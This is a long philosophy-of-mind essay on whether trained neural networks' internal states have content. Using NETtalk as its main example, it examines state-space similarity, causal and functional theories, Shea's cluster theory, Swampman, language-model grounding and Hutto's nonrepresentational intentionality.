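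The high correlations may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because every network had to learn the same five categories. Suppose that two networks, each with at least four hidden units, gather the samples of each colour into a tight cluster and place the five clusters equally far apart. In each network's list, distances between samples of the same colour will be close to zero, and all other distances will be close to one fixed value. The two lists will correlate almost perfectly, although nothing in either arrangement distinguishes red from blue. Laakso and Cottrell's networks did better than this, since their cluster trees grouped the colours much as people do, but the correlations do not show how much of the agreement came from this finer structure.

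### What the measure leaves out

Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell had solved the wrong problem. The axes in Churchland's drawing of faces stand for properties of faces, but the axes of a hidden layer stand for neurons. They compared asking how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers. In their view, the question about brains is a good one but has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

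Churchland could answer that similarity of meaning consists in distances between neural states. A third network shows why he would need an argument for this. Network C learns to name colours, and its patterns are (0, 0) for orange, (3, 0) for red and (0, 4) for yellow. The distances are 3, 4 and 5, exactly as in networks A and B, with red and yellow furthest apart, as we might expect. If distances alone fixed content, network C's pattern for orange would have the same content as network A's pattern for the "c" of "cat", but the two networks are plainly about different things.

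Laakso and Cottrell's measure does not lead to this conclusion in practice, because they compare only networks that receive the same inputs, and they pair the patterns that each input produces in the two networks. Networks A and C share no inputs, so someone has to choose a pairing. Pairing "cat" with orange, "kit" with red and "cell" with yellow gives a correlation of 1. Swapping the colours paired with "cat" and "kit" lowers it to 0.5. The shape of the triangle favours one pairing over the others, but it does not indicate that one network deals with spelling and the other with colour.

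A defender could object that three points are too few, and that a rich enough structure might fit only one domain. For example, 79 colours would be very unlikely to have the same 3,081 pairwise distances as NETtalk's 79 correspondences. This answers the colour example well, but it doesn't help when two domains share a structure for a reason. In NETtalk, each speech sound always goes with the same articulation, so any arrangement that fits the sounds will fit the articulations equally well, however many points it has.

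Calvo Garzon takes this problem much further, using an example from W. V. Quine. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. They may mean a rabbit or an undetached part of one, since the two always appear together. Calvo Garzon imagines one network that learns the foreign language and two that learn rival translations of it. One translation refers to white rabbits and white cats, and the other to white things that are 99% of a rabbit or a cat. "White" is related to the animal words in the same way in both, so he expects the two networks to match the foreign one equally well. Churchland accepts that their overall structures would match, but thinks the second translation would differ in finer details because it needs words for percentages and parts. Calvo Garzon replies that a network with a full English vocabulary would have those words anyway. Nobody had trained the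 networks, so the disagreement was about what they would do.

### Can causes supply the subject?

The causal part of Churchland's later theory can separate spelling from colour, because letters cause the patterns in network A and light causes those in network C. Fodor and Lepore think conceding this role to causation makes the distances unnecessary. They ask why causal relations to dogs can't give the concept of a dog its content directly, if causal relations to red things can give one part of the system its content.

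One possible answer is that a state's cause determines which thing it is about, while its distances from other states determine how it represents that thing. Suppose that NETtalk wrongly gives "have" the vowel of "gave". The letters in the window could make the hidden pattern about the "a" of "have", while the pattern's position among those for the vowel of "gave" could make it represent this "a" as having that vowel. The pattern would then misrepresent the word. This is the most promising use of distances, because it is not obvious how a state could be wrong if its cause alone determined its content. But the answer works only if that region of the space already stands for the vowel of "gave". The distances do not establish this, because they do not make the region stand for a vowel rather than a colour.

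Similarity is also too loose to provide a correctness condition. Fodor and Lepore point out that "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead, and that being comatose on his deathbed is similar but not enough. In NETtalk, /g/ is close to /k/ because they differ only in voicing. If the pattern for the "c" of "cat" meant only something similar to "this letter has the sound /k/", it would be unclear whether pronouncing "cat" as "gat" was a mistake. Things are also similar only in some respect. The 1987 tree and Rosenberg's tree grouped NETtalk's vowels in different respects, and neither grouping is simply correct.

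Differences in what people know also make their internal states hard to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of two people's concepts of their grandmothers, which involve different names, faces and characters. If everything people know affects the distances between their states, those distances will differ greatly between people. Calvo Garzon observes that Laakso and Cottrell did not test this, since all their networks learned from versions of the same data, and Cottrell told him that they had not meant to. NETtalk raises the same problem on a small scale. Versions trained on a child's speech and on a dictionary might arrange their patterns differently, but that would be an odd reason to deny that both are about pronunciation.

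### Resemblance to the domain

Theories of structural resemblance compare a network with its subject matter rather than with another network. On these theories, a set of states represents a domain if the relations among the states match the relations among the things in the domain, much as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Churchland moved in this direction in *Plato's Camera*. The review *Harper's Fishing Nets* calls the resulting view "Domain-Portrayal Semantics" and describes his claim that the brain learns maps of objective domains of features.

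Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, looked for such resemblance with an extended version of Laakso and Cottrell's method. A broad range of networks that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements of internal states that matched the structure of human colour judgements. In simple networks that categorised faces, the arrangement varied from one network to another and sometimes seemed to reflect artificial relations more than any intuitive likeness between the faces. Townsend takes the colour results as support for structural resemblance, and they do show that it can arise through training. But the face networks suggest that a network can deal with a domain without mirroring its structure in any particular way. If resemblance fixed content, these networks would differ in what they represented even where they put the same faces in the same categories.

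In *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, Moisl (2023) makes the most ambitious claim for resemblance. Moisl accepts John Searle's view that the symbols in an ordinary computer program have meaning only for the people who interpret them, and looks for a physical mechanism whose states would be about things without an interpreter. Its main component is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. One such network received the 26 letters of the alphabet as pictures of 12 × 12 dots. A cluster tree of its hidden-layer patterns resembled a cluster tree of the pictures.

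Moisl calls a mapping that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism, and proposes that it makes the hidden patterns intrinsically about the letters. The full proposal covers a larger model that links spoken words to things seen, and it has four conditions. The system must produce its representations through its own causal contact with the environment. The things represented must determine the physical form of the representations. The representations must be similar in structure to the domain, and they must affect the system's behaviour.

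A network can compress its input only so far and still preserve distances. Moisl used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce the 144 numbers for each letter to 50, and the tree did not change. Reducing them to three changed it considerably, and the minimum seemed to be about 25. Not every linear transformation preserves the proportions between distances, although Moisl states that they all do. Doubling the horizontal coordinates of network A's triangle turns distances of 3, 4 and 5 into 6, 4 and 7.2, so that "cat" is closer to "cell" than to "kit". Principal component analysis preserves distances when it keeps all the dimensions, because it is then a rotation, but this result does not extend to networks in general.

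NETtalk is a more serious problem for the proposal. Its input code treats all letters as equally different, so "cell" is as far from "sell" as from "tell". A hidden layer that preserved these distances would be little use, because the network has to give "cell" and "sell" the same first sound and "tell" a different one. In Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, too, hidden distances correlated only weakly with input distances, averaging 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one. If a state were about the input to the extent that it preserved the input's structure, NETtalk's hidden patterns would become less about letters as they became more useful for pronunciation.

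If these patterns resemble the domain of sounds instead, something other than resemblance has to pick out sounds as the relevant domain. NETtalk never receives any sounds, so Moisl's causal conditions favour the letters. Moisl admits that the model does not cover abstract categories, such as "human", that have no sensory form, and a letter-to-sound correspondence seems abstract in the same way.

Resemblance is also symmetric. The pictures of the letters resemble the hidden patterns as much as the patterns resemble the pictures, but nobody thinks the pictures are about the patterns. Moisl can explain the difference, because the pictures cause the patterns and not the reverse. But then the causal conditions give the patterns their object, while resemblance describes how the network organises its information about that object. The dissertation *Neurosemantics* (2002) assigns the roles similarly.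 It describes the cortex as a machine that builds models with the same structure as parts of the environment, but it makes a model's content depend on how evolution designed the machine and on the machine's history of interaction with its surroundings.

### Convergence between large models

Researchers have since found that much larger networks also show the kind of agreement that impressed Churchland. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) examines the best-known interpretation of this agreement, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues tested whether pairs of inputs that are similar for one model are also similar for another, a method close to Laakso and Cottrell's. They found that agreement increased as models became larger and more capable, even between models with different designs and between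 image models and text models. They suggested that the models are converging because they are all learning the structure of one underlying reality.

If separately trained models have similar internal states, and the similarity is not an accident of their design, a common cause in their data probably explains it. But comparing the models still requires outside information about what their inputs are. To compare a model of images with a model of text, researchers need pairs that people have already matched, such as a photograph and its caption.

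Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models does not determine what their states represent. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to the pattern of light that a dog reflects, or to a horse in poor light. Even if two models respond in the same way to all of these, it is still unclear whether the state represents dogs or whether the response to the horse is an error. Convergence on a shared structure can rule out domains with a different structure, but it cannot determine whether the state represents a dog or the light the dog reflects.

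Some of the agreement may also be spurious. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the earlier signs of convergence disappeared. A more modest, local agreement remained, which they called "Aristotelian" in contrast to the Platonic kind.

Even a real similarity between two systems' internal states can mislead people about how the systems work. Neuroscientists compare brains with deep networks using representational similarity analysis, a method much like Laakso and Cottrell's. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that studies of primate vision may have reached contradictory conclusions because researchers mistakenly inferred a common mechanism from such comparisons. There are also many rival measures of similarity, and according to The Transmitter's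 *Mind over metrics*, researchers have still not settled what makes two neural systems alike.

Landau and Keren recommend asking what a model's activations do in a particular task, and which later parts of the model use them, before deciding what the activations represent. The philosopher Nicholas Shea likewise treats clusters of hidden patterns as possible vehicles of content, but explains their content by the network's training and use.

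## Can training make a state about one thing rather than another?

Similarities between NETtalk's states do not settle whether the states are about spelling, sound or articulation, and a theory based only on the states' causes has trouble explaining how they could be wrong. Training might help with both problems because it corrects a network against a standard, but it is hard to say what that standard is. NETtalk was trained to match its outputs to symbols in a file, and those symbols were there to record how someone had pronounced English. The resulting patterns in its hidden units could therefore be about the pronunciation or only about the symbols.

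### The limits of correlation

Shea says in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that one property carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the other's probability. NETtalk's pattern for the "c" of "cat" carries this sort of information about the letter "c", the "a" after it, the sound /k/ and the symbol for /k/ in the training file. An untrained NETtalk would carry some of it too, since different letters produce different patterns even when the weights are random. Correlational information is therefore too common to make a state about one thing in particular.

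Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't settle what a state is about. Suppose a hidden pattern occurs for the "a" in 19 words where it is pronounced as in "gave" and also, wrongly, for the "a" in "have". When the pattern occurs, there is a 95% chance that the "a" is pronounced as in "gave", but a 100% chance that it is either pronounced that way or in the word "have". If the pattern is about whatever it correlates with best, it is about this either-or condition, and its response to "have" is correct. The same reasoning would make any mistake count as correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren think any good theory of representation has to address it.

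Fodor's own solution was to ask which correlation depends on the other. The pattern is about the vowel of "gave" if it responds to "have" only because it responds to that vowel, and not the other way round. Shea tries this on the hidden patterns that NETtalk produces for vowels, which also correlate with the shapes of certain letters. The correlation with shapes plausibly depends on the correlation with vowels, since the network came to respond to those shapes only because doing so helped it pick out vowels.

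That is true of how NETtalk learned, but not of how it works once trained. The trained network detects vowel sounds only through letters. If English spelling changed overnight, its hidden patterns would still track the letters but no longer the sounds. Fodor's test therefore picks out vowels only if we apply it to the network's past. Shea (2003) makes the related criticism in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that the dependence holds in a trained network only because a person trained it to respond to one property and not to others.

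### Functions as standards

Unlike correlation, function allows for misrepresentation, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. On the definition de Sousa uses, a process has the function of producing a result if it exists, or continues to exist, because processes of its kind have generally produced that result. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the standard example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Evolution gave the frog's brain, eyes and tongue the function of catching flies, so we can say the frog misrepresented the dirt as a fly.

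Dretske and Millikan build different theories on this idea. In Dretske's theory, which Ramsey criticised, a state has the function of indicating whatever condition gave it its role. Millikan focuses more on whatever uses the state. For example, a honeybee's dance has the function of making other bees respond in a certain way, and it succeeds because its features correspond to the presence of nectar. If there is no nectar where the dance sends the bees, the dance is false.

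The theories may give different answers about NETtalk. The network received only letters as input, so during training its pattern for the hard "c" most directly indicated a "c" followed by a letter such as "a" or "o". A follower of Dretske therefore has some reason to say that the pattern is about letters. But the output /k/ was right only when the "c" had the sound /k/, which is the kind of fact that matters in Millikan's theory. A follower of Dretske could reply that the pattern also indicated the sound, by way of the letters, and that training strengthened the pattern's effects for that reason.

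A state's function doesn't always determine exactly what the state represents. If nearly all the small moving objects in the ponds where frogs evolved were food, the frog's history can't determine whether its cells represent food or small moving objects. Similarly, NETtalk's training can't determine whether its states represent sounds or articulations, because its output code never separated the two. But the symbols in the training file sometimes didn't match the sounds of English, which makes NETtalk a better test than the frog.

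### Are learned states less arbitrary than symbols?

Bechtel (1989), in *Connectionism and Intentionality*, argues that learning ties a network's states to their objects more closely than a classical program's symbols are tied to theirs. If a program does two different jobs equally well, nothing in its symbols makes them about one job rather than the other, and its users have to supply the interpretation. Adding a causal link between object and symbol leaves the symbol just as arbitrary, because it is still only the one that the object happens to trigger. The link also cannot easily explain error, or why a word can stand for different things in different contexts.

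A network's hidden patterns form as it learns to respond to its inputs. Bechtel's example is Geoffrey Hinton's network that learned a British and an Italian family tree. Given a person and a relationship, it had to name the relative. The 24 input units for people fed only six hidden units, so the network could not keep a separate hidden unit for each person. After training, the hidden units encoded a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input code marked none of these. Bechtel concludes that such patterns are about the situations they respond to, much as a biological adaptation is an adaptation to the situations that shaped it. The patterns can also vary with context. A pattern for a ball might be closer to the usual pattern for a baseball on one occasion and for a basketball on another.

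The argument depends less on networks than Bechtel suggests. If NETtalk's weights happened to solve some problem about colours, nothing in the weights would make them about English. Their connection to English comes from their training on it, and a classical program that learned its symbols from examples could have the same kind of history. Bechtel grants that a defender of symbols might borrow parts of the strategy.

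Bechtel also admits that researchers choose the codes in which these networks receive their inputs, and hopes that networks with real sensors will avoid the problem. It is harder to explain how a network could represent something that doesn't exist. Bechtel suggests that a pattern produced by activity inside the network represents a unicorn if a unicorn would produce the same pattern. But a horse with a false horn might produce it too, so the disjunction problem returns. NETtalk raises a more immediate problem, because Bechtel says that hidden patterns are about whatever supplies the input, which in this case is letters, but training corrected the network's choice of sound.

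### Shea's theory of clusters

Shea's thesis gives training a more exact role, in a theory meant for networks like NETtalk. Shea begins with the vehicles, the network states that carry content. Researchers often assume that each hidden unit stands for whatever its preferred inputs have in common, and that a whole pattern of activation combines these features. Shea objects that the features tend to be long lists of unrelated conditions, that they are rarely the same in two networks trained on the same task, and that they can be found just as well in a network with random weights.

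Shea proposes that the vehicles are clusters of points in hidden state space. To find them, a researcher trains the network until it gets most of the training samples right, freezes the weights, presents the samples again, and plots the hidden pattern for each sample that the network classifies correctly. Points that lie close together and far from the rest form a cluster. Distance matters because nearby points send similar signals to the next layer, which tends to respond to them in similar ways.

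When a cluster is active, it represents the current sample as having a certain property. Shea's rule picks out the property by three requirements:

- The samples that activate the cluster have it in common.
- It distinguishes them from the samples that activate other clusters.
- It is relevant to whether a sample has the properties that the outputs stand for, either as a cause or as part of what having those properties consists in.

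Suppose the "c" of "cat", the "c" of "cow" and the "k" of "kit" all fall into one cluster. All three have the sound /k/, though they aren't all the same letter. This sound distinguishes them from the "c" of "cell" and is plainly relevant to the output. The cluster therefore represents the letter in the middle of the window as having the sound /k/. If the "c" and "k" words formed separate clusters, the one for "cat" and "cow" would represent the letter as a "c" with the sound /k/. In either case the cluster's content is a complete claim, although the cluster has no separate parts for the letter and the sound.

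The network's outputs limit the candidates for this content to properties that matter for pronunciation, and the samples determine which of those properties the cluster follows. Shea also excludes contrived properties, such as being red or blue or green or yellow, on the grounds that they play no part in the laws of nature. This requires a distinction between natural and contrived properties, which he does not try to explain but thinks philosophers need for other reasons.

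The theory allows for error. If a trained NETtalk is given "cello" for the first time, the "e" may put the hidden pattern in the cluster for the soft "c". The network then falsely represents the "c" as having the sound /s/. A hidden state can be false even when the output is right, if a later step happens to cancel the mistake.

Shea's main reason for speaking of content is that networks succeed on new samples. NETtalk, for example, got most phonemes right in words it had not been trained on. If the new words fall into the old clusters, we still need to explain why that leads to correct sounds. The explanation is that the clusters track a property the new words share with the old ones. Shea contrasts this with an unpublished case of a network that learned to tell photographs of tanks from photographs without tanks, but failed badly on a new batch. The photographer had taken the tank pictures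 in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light.

NETtalk fits the theory less neatly than Shea supposes. Shea says its outputs do not mark the distinction between vowels and consonants, so the hidden layer must have developed it as a step towards identifying individual phonemes. But in the 1987 network, the three output units for vowel height do mark it. Rosenberg's version, with one output unit for each phoneme, is a better example. The published tree also grouped only averaged patterns, so it cannot show that the patterns for individual letters form clusters.

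Distance is also a problem, because two hidden patterns can lie far apart and still have the same effect on NETtalk's outputs. Shea suggests a refinement that would help. It measures how sharply the next layer's response changes across the state space, and redraws the clusters along the boundaries where the response changes sharply. The vehicles would then depend partly on how the network uses its hidden patterns.

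### When content begins

On Shea's theory, the hidden layer of an untrained network represents nothing, because its activation patterns have not yet formed clusters. Training turns states that only carried correlational information into representations. Shea uses this against Fodor's argument that no one can learn a basic concept. Fodor held that learning is testing hypotheses, and that a learner must already have the concept of a vowel to frame a hypothesis about vowels. But back-propagation adjusts NETtalk's weights without framing any such hypothesis, and the network still comes to group its inputs into vowels and consonants. We can therefore explain how the network learned something new without attributing any earlier thoughts about vowels to it.

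It is less clear when during training the content appears. NETtalk got few phonemes right in its babbling stage, so there would be few points from which to identify Shea's clusters. But it already treated vowels and consonants differently, so it is natural to say that contents such as "this is a vowel" came before contents such as "this has the sound /k/".

Suppose the network had learned the hard "c" but not the soft one, and gave "cell" a /k/. Its pattern might have falsely represented the "c" of "cell" as a /k/, or it might have represented only the letter. Shea's procedure excludes "cell" because the network gets it wrong. If the remaining samples in the cluster include the "k" of "kit", they share only the sound, so the network has misrepresented the "c" of "cell". If they are all "c"s, they share both the letter and the sound, and the procedure doesn't clearly determine which one the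 pattern represents. On this theory, content probably has no exact starting point, and it may become more definite as the clusters divide.

### When the network corrects its file

The child's speech that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used as their first training text was difficult because the same word often had several pronunciations, and speakers dropped or changed sounds at the edges of words. They report that some of the trained network's errors were "actually corrections to inconsistencies in the original training corpus". They give no examples, but the variation in the speech makes this plausible.

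Suppose that the seven characters " and th", with the "d" in the middle, come up ten times in the text. In nine cases the file gives the "d" the symbol /d/, and in the tenth it gives the symbol for a silent letter. The correct value for the output unit "stop" is then 1 nine times and 0 once. The network receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same output *s* each time, and its total squared error on this unit is

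$$9(1 - s)^2 + s^2$$

This is smallest when *s* is 0.9. The other units for /d/ behave the same way, so the program will choose /d/ all ten times and count the tenth as an error.

Whether it really is an error depends on what the network's state is about and on what went wrong in the file. The transcriber may have left out a /d/ that the child pronounced, or the child may have dropped the /d/ and the transcriber recorded this faithfully. In a third, hypothetical case, the child said /d/ but the transcriber wrote /t/ for this "d" all ten times, so the network learned to answer /t/. The table shows when each possible content would be true, taking the dictionary pronunciation as correct English.

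| What the state says about the "d" | Transcriber missed one /d/; network answers /d/ | Child dropped one /d/; network answers /d/ | Transcriber always wrote /t/; network answers /t/ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has this symbol here | False | False | True |
| The file usually has this symbol in such places | True | True | True |
| The child made this sound here | True | False | False |
| English gives the letter this sound here | True | True | False |

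The network's so-called correction is a mistake if the state is about the label on file, but if the state is about English pronunciation, the network is right and the file is wrong, or at least atypical. Anyone who bases content on training has to say which of these the state is about, and why.

The training procedure gives a reason to think that NETtalk's hidden patterns are about the file, because every change to the network's weights depended on the symbols in the file and none depended on the child's voice. Dretske's theory therefore has to explain why the patterns did not acquire the function of indicating those symbols. One possible answer is that the symbols mattered only as evidence. A student who learns French from a textbook with a misprint ends up with a false belief about French, not a true belief about the textbook. But the student already knows that the book is about French,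 and NETtalk has nothing equivalent to that knowledge.

Bechtel has to specify which environment the hidden patterns are an adaptation to, since the network's surroundings during training consisted of two files. A defender of Millikan's theory could point to the people who listened to the synthesiser's speech, because they needed English sounds and had no use for symbols that matched a transcript. But no listener's reaction changed a weight. Listeners could influence only whether Sejnowski and Rosenberg kept the network and built others like it.

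On Shea's theory, the network can count as right. Even if we score the outputs by the file, the tenth "d" counts as misclassified, so it doesn't help fix the content of the cluster. The other samples give the cluster the content that the letter has the sound /d/, which can also be true of the tenth "d". But Shea's outputs get their content from what the modeller takes them to stand for. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took theirs to stand for pronunciation, as their word "corrections" shows. They also added the stress marks to the file themselves, so that the text would sound natural when DECtalk spoke it. The verdict that the network corrected its file therefore depends on its designers' purpose.

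The interpretation in the second row of the table is the hardest to rule out. If the hidden patterns are about the usual symbol for letters in such places, they are true in all three cases, and training will tend to keep them true whatever mistakes the file contains. Training alone seems able to make a state about the usual symbol. A theory on which the state is about English also needs to include the reason those particular symbols were in the file.

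### Many goals or evolved goals?

Perhaps the problem with NETtalk is that its task is so narrow. Smolensky, as de Sousa quotes him, held that a system is cognitive only if it maintains a large number of "goal conditions" in a wide variety of environments. A river or a thermostat does not qualify because it can satisfy few goals. One of Smolensky's examples is inferring missing information about the environment from partial information. NETtalk does something like this when it supplies a sound for a letter, but it does nothing else, so it would rank low by this standard.

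De Sousa replies that making a thermostat more complex would not give it aboutness of its own, because its purpose would still belong to the people who designed it or use it. Talk of goals also raises the question of whose goals they are. De Sousa defines functions to include evolved, intended and artificial ones, but requires an evolved function for intrinsic representation. This requirement is meant to distinguish the eye from a falling stone. Cells in the visual system detect edges by in effect taking a second derivative of brightness, and a stone's fall also follows equations, but only the cells are there because of what their activity does for the animal. De Sousa draws on the philosopher Mohan Matthen, who argues that selection favours creatures whose actions fit what their senses detect.

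The reply to Smolensky is convincing, since borrowed purposes are still borrowed however many there are. The restriction to evolution is harder to defend, because NETtalk's weights fit de Sousa's general definition of a function fairly well. Back-propagation stops changing the weights once the outputs are close enough to correct, so the final weights persist because of the results they produce. Unlike an eye, they did not come from competition within a population, but it is not obvious why that should matter for content.

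Human reading is also a problem for the restriction. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved states with the function of indicating a soft "c", so a child acquires such states by learning, often with a teacher who points out mistakes. De Sousa could say that the child's states inherit a function from an evolved ability to learn. Shea makes a similar suggestion about learning from reward, where evolution may give the reward signal its content. If that is right, the important difference between the child and NETtalk is the source of the error signal.

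De Sousa partly concedes this in a note on kinds of supervision. The note places NETtalk at the most supervised level, because the program supplies the exact correct value for each output. A device at the least supervised level would find its own categories, guided only by very general values, and de Sousa says that Searle's objection about borrowed meaning would have no force against it. But natural selection would not have produced such a device any more than it produced NETtalk. In the note, then, the important question is whether someone imposed the categories. By that standard NETtalk is a mixed case, since people imposed the phonemes, but in Rosenberg's version nobody specified which phonemes were vowels.

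### Swampman and a swamp network

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a challenge for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks exactly as Davidson would, but has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. Davidson and Millikan both accept that on their theories Swampman has no thoughts.

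Shea thinks the Swampman case matters, though some philosophers dismiss it as too improbable. For him, the point is that past causes affect the present only through what they have left behind. If everything Swampman does depends on his present state, it is hard to see why his past should determine what his states are about.

Suppose lightning produces a copy of NETtalk with the same weights. (An ordinary copy on another computer is different because its weights result from the original's training.) The network produced by lightning gives the "c" of "cat" a /k/, and its hidden patterns form the same clusters. Shea says the case for giving these clusters content is weaker, because there was no training and so there is no success beyond the training samples to explain. We could still use the clusters to describe how the network processes its inputs, and perhaps label them with properties of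 English words.

This reply only partly succeeds. The swamp network would pronounce the dictionary exactly as well as the original, and the way its clusters sort letters by sound would help explain each correct answer in the same way. But its past cannot explain why its weights suit English. The fit is an extraordinary accident in the swamp network, whereas in the original it is the expected result of training. This difference is a reason to require a history if contents should explain the fit, but not if they need only explain what the network does next.

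Shea later took a more moderate position, which Landau and Keren describe. A new Swampman has no settled contents, but it can acquire them as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into successful habits. The functions that matter need not come from evolution, so artificial networks could have them too. But if a swamp network happened to be perfect, with every output already close enough to its correct value, a pass through the training file would leave all its weights unchanged. The network would have been open to correction without receiving any. It would be odd if its states had become about English as a result, but equally odd if they had not, since more training would never change anything.

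### Can predicting text reach beyond text?

Language models raise again, on a much larger scale, the question of whether a trained state is about the training labels or the things those labels stand for. They learn by predicting text, so the text has the same role as the transcripts used to train NETtalk. A model might learn only which words usually follow which, or its states might have functions that concern the things the words are about.

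Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, adapt a puzzle of Stevan Harnad's. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, and never finds out what the words stand for. Language models compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but nothing seems to connect those numbers to the world either. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the states of some language models can be about things in the world, but they don't claim that the models understand anything. They also argue that having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be about the world.

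Their argument rests on two conditions, and they kept both in a 2026 version, which Rhee discusses in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026). A state must have a suitable causal and informational connection with the thing it is about, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The connection can run through text. Grindrod points out that people today are connected to Aristotle only through text, yet they can still talk about him. According to Rhee, the world shapes what people do, what they do shapes their language, and training on that language shapes a language model's weights and states.

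The condition about function is harder to meet. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021, in a view he has since modified, that predicting words is a task concerned only with relations between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière have some sympathy with this, and look for functions that go further. As Grindrod reports, they find three possible sources:

- After the main training, developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward true answers, the model may acquire the function of matching the facts.
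- A prompt that contains an example of a completed task may set a standard of correctness that goes beyond predicting the next word.
- A model may pick up the standards of a limited domain from the text alone. GPT-4, for instance, can play tic-tac-toe without receiving the rules.

The last suggestion matters because it doesn't depend on human ratings, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also notes.

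Grindrod objects that adjusting a model based on ratings is too small a part of training to determine whether the model has aboutness. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before it. A model could also learn, in just the same way, to predict an elaborate artificial language in which no expression referred to anything.

The point about size is not decisive, because a state's function depends on why it has its role, and a short period of training could give an existing state a new role. Ratings have a different weakness, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true. When a rater wrongly marks down a true answer, the adjustment pushes the model towards the rater's opinion, just as a transcriber's consistent mistake would push NETtalk towards the wrong sound. One can say that the model's function is to match the facts only by appealing, again, to the developers' reason for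 collecting the ratings.

The artificial language is a stronger objection. Othello-GPT's internal states for the board squares plausibly have the function of tracking the position, so predicting text can give a model functions that concern more than the next symbol. But the position follows from the list of moves, and a computer could generate such lists without any board or players. The example shows that a model's states can be about a structure behind the text, but not that they can be about particular things the text mentions, such as a city or a person.

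Grindrod argues that we should ask whether the words a model produces are meaningful, and answer using Millikan's theory of language. On that theory, people keep repeating a word because its use serves both speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its function. No thought has to accompany the word each time. An ant that accidentally traces a sentence in the sand has not used it meaningfully, because the sentence's function has nothing to do with why the marks are there. A language model produces a word because it has analysed how people use that word, and they use it as they do because of its function. Grindrod therefore counts the model's words as meaningful, but not those of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, because that program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people use the word.

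The line between these two programs is not very clear. The simple program also repeats words in an order that people chose for their own purposes, so the words' functions help explain its output too, though to a lesser extent. Grindrod accepts that functions explain a model's words differently from how they explain a human speaker's, and thinks the idea needs further work.

Even if Grindrod is right about words, the argument doesn't extend to inner states. The symbol /k/ stands for a sound because phoneticians use it that way, regardless of whether it comes from NETtalk, DECtalk's look-up table or the version of NETtalk without hidden units. Similarly, a language model could produce meaningful words even if none of its activations were about anything, because the words have a long history of use among people and the activations have only the history of the model's training.

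## Can a system be directed at something without saying anything about it?

An arrow can miss its target without being false. Training may have directed NETtalk's hidden patterns at pronunciation in a similar sense, without making them represent it. The philosopher Daniel Hutto has defended two versions of this idea. In the 1990s he argued that some states have correctness conditions although they are not representations. In later work with Erik Myin and Glenda Satne, he argues that the most basic minds have targets but no correctness conditions.

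### Hutto's argument about networks

Hutto (1999), in *Cognition without representation?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A representation, properly so called, has objective and systematic content.
2. Connectionist networks without systematic structure process a nonconceptual form of intentionality. Its correctness conditions come from a "modest biosemantics", a theory that bases them on biological function.
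3. This form of intentionality is therefore not properly representational.

A state is "nonconceptual" if a creature can be in it without having the concepts we would use to describe it. In *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Hutto explains objectivity and systematicity with Ronald Chrisley's example of an infant who cannot yet think of a glass as existing unseen. The infant can tell from a voice that its mother is behind it. So it may be able to think of its mother as behind it and of a glass as in front of it, but it can't think of a glass as behind it. Its thoughts are not objective, because they don't present the glass as existing independently of the infant. They are not systematic either, because the infant cannot recombine their parts.

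NETtalk could easily have a gap of this kind. Each position in its window has its own input units, so a "k" in the middle and a "k" one place to the right share no weights. Suppose the training words contained "k" only as a first letter, as in "kit", and the program presented each word by itself. No "k" would appear to the right of the letter the network had to pronounce. Since a weight changes only when its sending unit is active, the weights from the units for a following "k" would keep their random starting values. The network would have learned to pronounce the "k" in "kit", but nothing about how a "k" affects the "c" before it in "back". Ordinary training fills the gap only by supplying examples for each position.

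The claim that representations need objective and systematic content is the easiest part of the argument to reject. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Hutto quotes, holds that conceptual and nonconceptual content both represent, but in different ways. On that view, Hutto has only reserved the word "representation" for one kind of content. But Hutto's reason for thinking the two kinds differ in more than name is that only one of them can be true or false.

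### Correct but not true

Hutto wants nonconceptual states to help explain how creatures come to have concepts, including the concept of an objective world. The explanation would be circular if it took truth and reference for granted. But Hutto also thinks a state needs some kind of correctness condition to have content, so he proposes correctness conditions that are not truth conditions.

Hutto finds this kind of directedness in Millikan's notion of an "intentional icon". An icon is adapted to some feature of the world, corresponds to it by a mapping rule, and has the function of guiding whatever uses it. A bee dance, for example, guides the bees that watch it. Something can have a function that it rarely fulfils. The function of a sperm's tail is to get the sperm to an egg, even though few sperm reach one. A dance can also have a function that no earlier dance had, such as sending bees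 to a new meadow, because dances in general have the function of sending bees to nectar. If training can supply functions too, a hidden pattern in NETtalk for a word outside its training data could inherit a function from the way the network handles words in general.

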